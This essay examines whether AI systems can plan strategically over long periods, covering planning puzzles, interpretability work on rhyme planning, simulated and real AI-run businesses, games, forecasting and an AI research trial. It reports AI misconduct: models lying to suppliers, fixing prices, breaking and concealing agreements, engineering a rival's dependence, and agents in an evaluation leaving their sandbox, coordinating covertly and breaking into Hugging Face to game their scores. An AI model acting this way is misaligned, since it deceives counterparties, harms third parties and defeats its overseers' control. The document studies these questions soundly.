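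The one good defence of proportional cost is that reinforcement learning started as a small part of training, so for a while developers could increase it faster than their total budgets. Redwood Research suspected that GPT-5 owed little to a better base model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning than from further imitation of text. METR warned in 2025 that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost. If so, growth in horizons should slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget. But the latest second-hand figure is a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year, so strict proportionality looks unlikely, at least for software.

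The claim that feedback on strategy is scarce holds up better, because METR's software tasks hardly test it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* distinguishes a task's length from how easy it is to check. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software engineering tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. The 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. If this is even partly right, length on its own isn't much of an obstacle when a program can give the agent feedback on its progress. By contrast, models failed at designing new tests for METR, which a person could do in far less than a decade.

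Redwood's numbers may be too high. A reader's reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the real horizon on such tasks may be a few days or a week. Different people could work on parts of some large jobs at the same time, such as searching a program for security flaws, as with the two thousand unrelated letters. But this objection also makes the record on long software tasks weaker evidence about strategy.

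If training is too expensive, we can estimate when it will become affordable from its cost and the growth in computing power. That method doesn't work for scarce feedback, because faster chips don't shorten the wait to find out whether signing a lease was a mistake. If strategic planners have to learn mainly from the results of real long-range plans, they could be decades away. If they can learn mostly from text and shorter tasks, they could arrive soon after agents that handle month-long software projects.

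## Whether language models already know how to plan

Developers train language models on text that contains many accounts of planning. Military histories, politicians' memoirs and business-school case studies, for example, often explain what someone intended, what went wrong and what they did about it. Some researchers nevertheless think that language models have no mechanism for planning, so AI systems capable of strategic planning will require a new method. Others think that models have learned to plan by imitating people who do, and lack only a lasting goal and the means to act on it.

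### LeCun's case for a world model

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known defender of the view that planning needs a new method. In a position paper of 2022 he described what he thinks a planner has to contain. Its central part is a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts what comes next:

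next state = f(present state, action).

Another part gives each predicted state a score, which is higher the further the state is from the system's goal. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model, adds up the scores for each sequence, and starts on the one with the lowest total. Then it observes what happened and plans again.

A shopkeeper compares possible futures when she imagines signing a five-year lease, pictures a bad winter in the third year, and asks for a clause that lets her leave early. LeCun argues that predicting the next word involves no such comparison, and a language model spends about the same amount of computation on each word, however important the choice is. He also argues that errors accumulate as the output gets longer, and that text omits most of what people know about the physical world because they learned it as infants and never needed to write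 it down.

A language model can write down the state after each action, recognise a dead end, and go back to try something else, which amounts to running a world model in words. This is an inefficient way to plan because the text has to include every detail that might matter later. A chess position fits on one line, but the state of a neighbourhood and its shoppers wouldn't fit on a page. Puzzles with compact states are therefore a good test of whether language models can plan at all, though passing it wouldn't show that they can plan for a shop.

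### Blocks on a table

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues at Arizona State University, reports the best-known test of this kind. They used a classic puzzle called Blocksworld, in which a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. If the blue block is on the red one and the goal is to have red on blue, the plan has four steps: unstack blue from red, put blue down, pick up red, and stack red on blue. The prompt included all the rules, and a program checked every plan, so a fluent but impossible plan scored nothing.

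GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, or 35 percent. The researchers also gave one problem each to 50 people, and 39 of them (78 percent) found a valid plan. GPT-4 did worse at planning deliveries by truck and airplane, solving at most 14 percent of those problems. Extra training on solved examples hardly helped an older model, GPT-3, which then solved 20 percent of the Blocksworld problems.

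The researchers then disguised the puzzle by renaming the actions, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The logic was the same, so the new names would make no difference to ordinary planning software, but GPT-4 solved only one problem out of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its earlier successes probably came from matching patterns in text rather than from reasoning.

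People might also struggle with the disguised version, and the researchers had no human results for it. But GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the problems even when they gave it the key to the disguise. A person with the key would translate the problem back and solve it as before.

They also distinguished knowing which actions are available and what they lead to from putting those actions in an order that works. Planning in the real world requires both, and the distinction matters more for strategy than the scores do. Language models have learned a great deal about actions and their effects. They can produce a good-looking wedding plan because the steps of a wedding seldom interfere with one another and readers forgive small mistakes. Blocksworld problems specify the actions and their effects, so they test only the ordering, which GPT-4 did badly.

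### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which write out long private working before they answer. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within a week in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8 percent of the same 600 problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. It solved only 23.6 percent of 110 longer problems, which needed at least 20 steps, and most of its successes were on the shorter of these. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, while a conventional planning program solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

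Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked their finished plans. The table compares the two tests.

| System | Test | Normal names | Disguised names |
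|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Small Blocksworld problems | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Small Blocksworld problems | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | Small Blocksworld problems | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | Eight competition domains | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Eight competition domains | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Eight competition domains | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Eight competition domains | 68% | 64% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a 2023 competition track | Eight competition domains | 65% | 65% |

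GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps. By the formula for accumulating errors, an agent that never corrected a mistake would need to be about 99.96 percent reliable at each step to have an even chance of finishing a plan that long.

Replacing names with random strings no longer defeats the best model, though it doesn't always hide which puzzle is being posed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, including the box-pushing game Sokoban. But it lost seven problems in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognized, which suggests that memory of the puzzles doesn't explain its success. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) reports that models writing programs to solve such puzzles sometimes did better with meaningless symbols than with ordinary words, which is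 hard to explain if they depend on the words' associations.

Gemini's lead over the conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, is less impressive than it looks from the totals, because it comes entirely from two domains in which the same pattern of actions repeats many times. Scorpion Maidu solved 25 more problems than Gemini in the other six. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however wasteful, and they note that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

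Weaker results continued to appear. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reported a success rate of 21.9 percent. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan could be carried out, while a correct plan averaged 8.4 actions. In the paper's worked example, Qwen-Coder's plan begins by lifting a block off another block that it isn't on. A claim that language models can or can't plan is therefore of little use unless it names the model.

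These results refute the strong version of LeCun's view, at least where all the rules are written down. But a defender can fairly reply that imitating text didn't produce these results. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 problems, while GPT-5 solved 205, an improvement that Corrêa and colleagues attribute mainly to training for problems that require reasoning. If they are right, planning did need a new method, which arrived in 2024, about two years after the Arizona group first released its tests.

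### Having ideas and judging them

Rafael Harth, who writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating thoughts from assessing them. When working on a hard problem, a system could be excellent at having ideas but poor at deciding which to keep. Those decisions matter more in a longer chain of thought, because a bad idea kept early on undermines everything built on it.

The Arizona experiments fit this distinction well. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 Blocksworld problems it had previously failed, this time with a checking program to point out its errors. It solved 41 of them, after fewer than four rounds of correction on average. They also gave GPT-4's flawed plans to a conventional plan-repair program, which needed about nine search steps when it started from those plans and about 16 when it started from nothing. GPT-4 had useful ideas for these problems but needed another program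 to judge them. With the disguised names, it solved only 5 of 50 problems even with the checker's help. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) paired o1 with a checker in the same way, which guaranteed that any plan the combined system produced was correct.

Without a checker, o1-preview often misjudged whether a problem could be solved. The researchers altered 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could solve them. The model correctly called 27 of them unsolvable, but for 54 it wrote out a complete plan that couldn't work. On a disguised version of Blocksworld, it also declared 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible.

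Newer models must have become better at judging puzzles, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had no outside help. It isn't clear that this improvement carries over to strategy, where no program can supply the right answers. In METR's November update, models were strong at coding but worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, which is consistent with that doubt. Harth's distinction therefore points to the shortage of feedback. If that shortage is what holds models back, they may need better training signals more than a new architecture.

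### What a model prepares before it writes

The tests described so far assess the finished plan. Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it prepares something before writing it. In the best-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit".

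Before it wrote that second line, the model had activated internal features (patterns of activity associated with a concept) for words that rhyme with "it", and for "rabbit" in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) adds that the words before it also changed, making the phrase "a powerful habit". When the researchers suppressed the rhyming feature, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

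Finding a representation of a future word inside a model doesn't prove that the model planned it. A program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but plans nothing. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two conditions for planning. The representation has to cause the model to write that word later, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so this isn't backward planning.

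The researchers tested both conditions on the Qwen-3 family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if it is already planning to write "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest model in this test, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and it did worse when they switched off its features for the planned word.

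Rhymes were harder for the same model, which rhymed about 60 percent of the time. It usually wrote most of the second line with little preparation and looked back for the rhyme near the end. The researchers could often push it towards a different rhyme, but the words it wrote before that rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead (a token is a word or part of one) is rare in these models.

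Other papers are more positive. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar pair of conditions and reports implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the coming rhyme is concentrated at the end of the first line, on average eight tokens before the rhyming word, and appears only in larger models. That evidence comes from probes, which read information out of a model, so it wouldn't satisfy Hanna and Ameisen on its own.

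Researchers often study planning through rhymes, partly because few other kinds of text give clear results. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that nursery rhymes and web poetry are common enough in training text for models to develop separate features for each rhyming sound. A thorough search found no equally clear clusters of features for code or cooking, though models may plan recipes in a way the method can't detect.

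Planning a couplet is far simpler than planning an election campaign. The model plans about eight tokens ahead and writes all of them itself, and it's clear by the end of the line whether the rhyme worked. A campaign manager who books television time in March for October doesn't control what voters, journalists or the other candidate do in between. No model could hold a plan like that in its internal activity while it writes one line, so the plan has to be kept in notes and written reasoning, as it is for today's agents.

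The rhymes do undermine the argument that a system trained to predict the next word can't plan beyond it. Claude chooses its rhyme before writing the line, though nobody designed it to. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model to imitate text even discourages planning, because the model is always given the correct preceding words and never has to finish a line it has set up badly. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own output and does have to finish such lines, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

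### The planning overhang

If models have learned to plan from text, AI agents' abilities could jump suddenly when somebody gives the models goals. Larks, a forum writer, made this argument in *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* in 2024. People who worried about AI used to imagine a system that had goals from the start but very little ability, and that grew more capable year by year. For a while, such agents would have had about as much influence as an unremarkable person who was bad at planning. Instead, developers first built language models that were good at forecasting and planning but didn't pursue goals. An agent with goals could consult those models from its first day, so the harmless early period might never happen.

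Larks compares this to a "hardware overhang", in which powerful computers already exist when someone writes software that can make full use of them. The Arizona group's plan-repairing program is a small example. It had a goal and a way to search, and GPT-4's suggestions cut its work almost in half.

Larks concluded that because researchers will build agents anyway, it might be safer to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, to keep the overhang small. One commenter objected that a group can't lead the way towards dangerous AI and expect everyone else to stop when it stops. Another commenter's solution was to ban goal-maximizing agents and use language models in scaffolds, which could meet most of the demand. That commenter thought it was extraordinarily lucky to have powerful models without goals, and argued that the absence of human clones shows societies can choose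 not to build things scientists want to build.

A language model in a scaffold can be an agent by Carlsmith's standard, which treats the model and the software around it as one system, although the second objection assumes otherwise. So the scaffolds the commenter recommends are also the most likely way for the overhang to disappear gradually, as companies attach goals and tools to each new model.

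Luna poses a different problem for Larks's argument. It had a goal, $100,000, staff and a lease, and its underlying model had presumably learned a lot about retail. If the model had lacked only a goal and the means to act, Luna should have run the shop well, but it didn't. Larks could reply that an instruction in a scaffold is a weak substitute for training a model to pursue a goal. But then adding the goal would no longer be a quick step, because it would take a long course of reinforcement learning, with all the difficulties of slow feedback.

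### Whether anyone will want planners

Feasibility also depends on how hard developers try. In 2021 Carlsmith gave several reasons why they might automate most of the economy without building planners that understand power. Many tasks, such as translating and classifying proteins, don't seem to need such planners. Specialized systems may need less planning, as assembly line workers do. Planners could be dangerous, and some developers would rather not build systems that might deserve moral concern. He also thought the lack of any AI system at the time that combined planning with strategic awareness might be evidence for this possibility. That evidence is weaker now that companies deliberately build agents to run businesses.

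On the other side, Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect planners, and put the most weight on their usefulness. Planning is a powerful way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar situation that allows little trial and error, such as selling a new product or winning a war. Such work also requires some understanding of who has power and how to get it. He was cautious about this argument because people have often wrongly assumed that AI would need the same abilities as humans to do the same task. It still isn't obvious that the early programs that wrote complex code or played StarCraft did any high-level planning, though someone might have expected them to need it.

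His example of an automated chief executive shows how developers could build a planner from programs that are not planners themselves. One program predicts how a plan would affect a company's long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first one rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. Today's language models could probably do a passable job of the last three. The first is a world model in LeCun's sense, and if its predictions are bad, the other programs will help the company carry out bad plans.

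Carlsmith's second reason is that building a planner may be the most efficient approach even for tasks that don't require planning. Most useful tasks have little training data, so the best approach may be to train one general agent with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it. Developers who train on text from the whole internet would also find it hard to keep a model from learning how power works.

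Finally, a system trained hard enough to predict text might start making plans internally as a by-product, without its designers intending it or even being able to tell. Claude's rhyme planning is a very small example. Carlsmith gave this possibility less weight than the usefulness of planners, and said he would be substantially comforted if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

### A breakthrough or a short step

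If language models lack the mechanism for planning, the interval between human-level language AI and long-range strategic planning could last decades. Human-level language AI would keep improving at everything that fits into text, but it couldn't make plans that depend on an accurate picture of a changing world until someone invented a better world model. Computing power and strong incentives would make that invention more likely, but we couldn't predict its date from any trend. Once made, it might spread quickly, as reasoning training did.

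If language models already know how to plan, the interval should be a year or two at most, and it could end suddenly when developers find the right way to train a model to pursue distant goals. Under the by-product argument, there would be no interval, because planning would develop along with language ability.

The puzzle results support the shorter interval, because language models that seemed to lack this ability in 2023 were competitive with specialist software within about three years, while still predicting one token at a time. Luna's failures are evidence against the very shortest interval. They suggest that models lack the ability to keep track of a plan and judge it without being told the answer, rather than a goal, and that ability may not require a new architecture. If a newer model trained mostly on short tasks runs the same shop well, with the same kind of goal, tools and budget,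 it will be hard to argue that strategic planning requires a breakthrough.

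## How current systems do on tests of long-range strategy

Upgrading Luna to a newer model evidently did not fix its tendency to leave problems unaddressed. By July 2026 it was running on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the month before. One morning that July, an employee messaged to warn of a 30-minute delay, sent nothing more, and finally opened the shop an hour and a half after it was due to open. Luna logged "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

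That example covers one morning in one shop, but there is broader evidence from simulated businesses, other real businesses, games, a forecasting tournament and a trial of scientific research. The results are uneven. For example, AI systems have formed cartels in simulated markets but failed to keep a real café stocked with cakes.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. It has to order stock, negotiate with suppliers, set prices and pay daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries never arrive, and customers demand refunds. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed, according to a slide shown at the AI Engineer conference (2026).

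In the first version of the test, models could do the individual jobs but failed over thousands of steps. When profits fell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the FBI about an imagined cybercrime, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. The leading models now finish the year with a profit. The table combines the latest leaderboard with older scores from Futurism for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

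| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| A strong human strategy (estimate) | About $63,000 |

Astra earned almost twice as much as Opus 4.6, which had led the table in February 2026, but it ended with about a quarter of the human figure. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* attributes that figure to Andon Labs. It is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, so it doesn't show how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

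Newer models don't always do better. Opus 4.8 did worse than the models before it, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). On the conference slide, Fable 5 finished behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by much less than the margin of error on either score.

The test has two thousand turns over a year, or five or six a day, but most decisions have visible effects quickly. A bad price shows up in the week's sales, and a bad order in unsold stock a few weeks later. An agent could therefore do well by managing each of the 52 weeks competently, without ever giving something up in March for a benefit in December. A low score is stronger evidence that an agent can't plan over a long range than a high score is that it can, because an agent that can't manage the weeks is unlikely to manage the year.

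### Cartels and dependent rivals

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate rival vending machines and can make agreements with each other. The competition makes it more like a test of strategy, and some of the models' behaviour is direct evidence of whether they understand power.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Fable 5 planning to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. The model wrote that it saw a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In the Arena, it was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. In a separate set of simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

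Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. It offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by the Chinese model Kimi K3. After breaking its agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not mention it for a week while both competitors undercut the other machine.

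The stakes are small, but the models used what they knew about dependence and bargaining power to choose their own next moves, which Carlsmith requires for strategic awareness. They may have been imitating business writing, which is full of such tactics. Even so, the best way to predict what they do next is to ask what would give them more control over a rival.

### Businesses with real customers

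Project Vend, the vending machine at Anthropic's offices, was the first of the real businesses. Another machine, at the Wall Street Journal, went bankrupt. The AI running it started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, Futurism reports. Reporters also persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. The simulated test includes dishonest suppliers, but presumably not customers who try to ruin the business.

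Luna has done better than that. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts its sales over five months at about $20,000 and its model fees at about the same amount, though other reports put the fees well above sales. Some of its mistakes would be easy to fix, such as pricing a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the book normally costs $25. Others involve the law. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment rules unless the workers themselves watched for violations. A separate guardrail system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff when Luna breaks a rule. The shop's results would probably be worse without this human supervision.

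The clearest failure of foresight comes from Stockholm, where Andon Labs has an agent called Mona running a café. In the summer, Mona noticed that some pastries were being thrown away unsold, so it stopped ordering all fresh food. The only thing left to eat was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, reports that the display case was still empty in November, after Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some vowing never to return.

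Mona had solved the problem of wasted pastries, which appeared in the accounts as a cost the same evening. The accounts didn't record customers who stopped coming. A human owner might make the same mistake for a week, but would probably notice customers' faces at lunchtime. Mona kept the policy for months, though sales were falling and the staff knew why.

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs also think up their own businesses, and they compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses on its page, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a site called Santa Picked Up, were all losing money, with 11 sales and $1,142 in losses between them. Most new businesses lose money at first, and these losses are tiny, so the test will be more informative after a year.

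### Games without instructions

An AI agent running a business has been trained on a great deal of relevant text. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to remove that advantage. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the player must learn by playing what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score at release was about 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

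GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard scaffold, in a run that cost $26,000. With a second scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features, the same model scored 99.9 percent for $19,000. The second scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, as the programmer Simon Willison explains. The model still has to work out how to play, but 37 points of its score depend on the memory the scaffold supplies, so any claim about what the model can do should take that memory into account. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and scaffold among the most important unsolved measurement problems for long tasks.

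Results on longer games are mixed. In an August review of her forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which poor long-term choices hurt a player's chances, is harder. Agents with a scaffold built for the game won 6 of 10 attempts at the basic difficulty and none of 21 attempts two levels higher. A good human player with 50 hours of practice would do much better.

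Cotra chose games partly to see whether an agent improves with practice. In one experiment by Epoch AI, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complicated board game no better after 30 attempts, even though they could write notes about what they had learned. Patel says models lack this ability to learn on the job.

Negotiation games have a longer history as tests of AI, but the results are limited evidence about language models. In 2022, Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that their program Cicero had played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and scored more than twice the human average. A separate planning program chose the moves and Cicero's language model wrote messages to suit them, whereas in Vending-Bench Arena a language model both makes the decisions and writes the messages.

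### Picking which ventures will succeed

Part of strategy is telling a good plan from a bad one before anyone has tried it. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested large language models on this with 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects launched after the models' training ended, and the researchers registered every prediction before anyone knew how much the projects would raise.

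Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. For each pair, it read summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project would raise more money. A group of 346 experienced managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera without using any technology.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Share of the top five's money in its own top five |
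|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 85% |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking, and guessing would give 0. Gemini ordered 79 percent of the pairs correctly. The paper gives the best investor's figure as 67 percent in one place and about 60 percent in others.

The models' lead over the best human is less certain than the correlations suggest. Thirty projects are too few to rule out luck by the usual standard (p = 0.063), and Gemini was the best of about twenty models, so its score probably overstates its ability. The average model scored about 0.51, only a little above the best investor. Investors also care mainly about finding the few big winners, and the managers' combined ranking did that as well as most of the leading models. When the test was repeated with 26 other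 projects, the models scored somewhat lower, and no humans took part.

Even so, these 2025 models clearly weren't guessing. They predicted how thousands of strangers would respond to products that hadn't existed when their training ended. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that the task was narrow. The outcome was known within weeks, no competitor reacted to the prediction, and the forecaster didn't have to carry anything out. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the failures of Luna and Mona to simple ignorance of what customers want.

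### Six days of research

Research resembles strategy because a researcher has to commit to a direction long before knowing whether it will work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model and access to rented processors. It had to produce a paper good enough for the same conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

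The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug, which was in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

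The agents' main failure was poor judgement. Both began with ideas that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own first thoughts, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, rejected them all, and spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, writing up the claim that no such method could work. A reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

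The agents' scaffold included a reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished draft. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started a fresh copy of themselves with no memory of the failed approach, and they had the time and money to do so, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

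Some failures were simpler. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and the agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues call this "instruction drift", and it looks much like Luna's lost attendance policy. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, that agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

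Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards reporting a negative result instead of admitting that they had no result. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. It couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited that model's help with AI research. None of this makes the rejected papers look better, but a stronger model might do noticeably better on the same test.

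### Whether longer reasoning makes models less coherent

A long plan needs a long chain of reasoning and action, so it matters how errors behave as the chain grows. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no pattern.

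Models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. This was partly because harder questions need more thought. But even when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question, its errors were much less consistent, though it was about as accurate.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. In an invented example, an old model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a new one has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 25 to 60 percent, although the new model is more accurate and less erratic. Hägele and colleagues found something similar in the Qwen3 family. On the hardest questions, larger models made fewer errors, but the remaining errors tended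 to be less consistent, though the trend was noisy. On easy questions, larger models became more consistent. The strongest models they tested were from 2025.

For a sustained plan, the danger is that random errors accumulate. In the simplest case, each step knocks the plan off course by a random amount with variance σ². After n steps without correction, the variance is n × σ². If the agent instead corrects a fraction c of its deviation at every step, the variance levels off at

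σ² ÷ (1 − (1 − c)²).

After 2,000 uncorrected steps, about the length of a Vending-Bench run, a plan is typically 45 times as far off course as after one step. If the agent corrects just 10 percent of its deviation at each step, the plan typically stays within about 2.3 times the one-step deviation, however long the run. Longer chains therefore needn't ruin a plan, provided the agent can tell which way it has drifted. In the experiments, averaging the answers from several attempts also reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it can take only once, such as signing a lease.

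The worst failures in business and research, though, were consistent errors, which count as bias. Luna was repeatedly lenient about lateness, Mona left the display case empty for months, and Kirgis and colleagues found almost the same failures with a different model and scaffold. Running the agent many times and combining the results wouldn't remove such errors. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. That may be right for the exam questions and programming tasks they used, but it doesn't account for an agent that steadily pursues the right goal but does it badly.

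### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI went outside the limits of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

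Nobody had asked for the attack or set up the channel the agents used to coordinate, so the scaffold doesn't explain their cooperation. They worked out that something outside the test would help them with it, and together they attacked a real company to get it. This is good evidence of planning and of some understanding of the value of access. But the attack lasted about three days, so it provides almost no evidence about plans that take months.

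### The systems of 2026 against the definition

| Property | What the model does | What the scaffold or people do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Finds and exploits software flaws | Provide tools and repeated attempts | Probably met, in hacking |
| Agentic planning | Predicts results and chooses actions | Set the goal, run the loop, keep the records | Met by agents |
| Strategic awareness | Uses knowledge of power when it bargains | Supply the rivals and the market | Met in simulations, disputed elsewhere |
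| Plans over months or years | Chooses sensible individual steps | Store the plan, notice drift, step in | Not met |

Strength in one field is enough for a system to count as having advanced capability, and hacking is the best candidate. OpenAI has declared that Astra meets its Critical threshold, and Willison quotes scores for Astra of 100 percent on one test of exploiting software flaws and 42.4 percent on another, compared with 78.5 and 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Carlsmith's standard is the performance of the best human hackers. Neither score compares Astra with them, so the most we can conclude is that Astra probably meets the standard. The research trial suggests that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol fall well short of the standard in science, at least when they have to choose the direction themselves.

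It is now hard to dispute that AI systems can plan as agents. Astra worked out the aims of unfamiliar games and achieved them, and Fable 5 devised a way to control a rival's prices. We can predict what both systems will do by asking what would serve their objectives, just as we can predict that a traveller will rebook a cancelled flight. This conclusion applies to the combination of model and scaffold.

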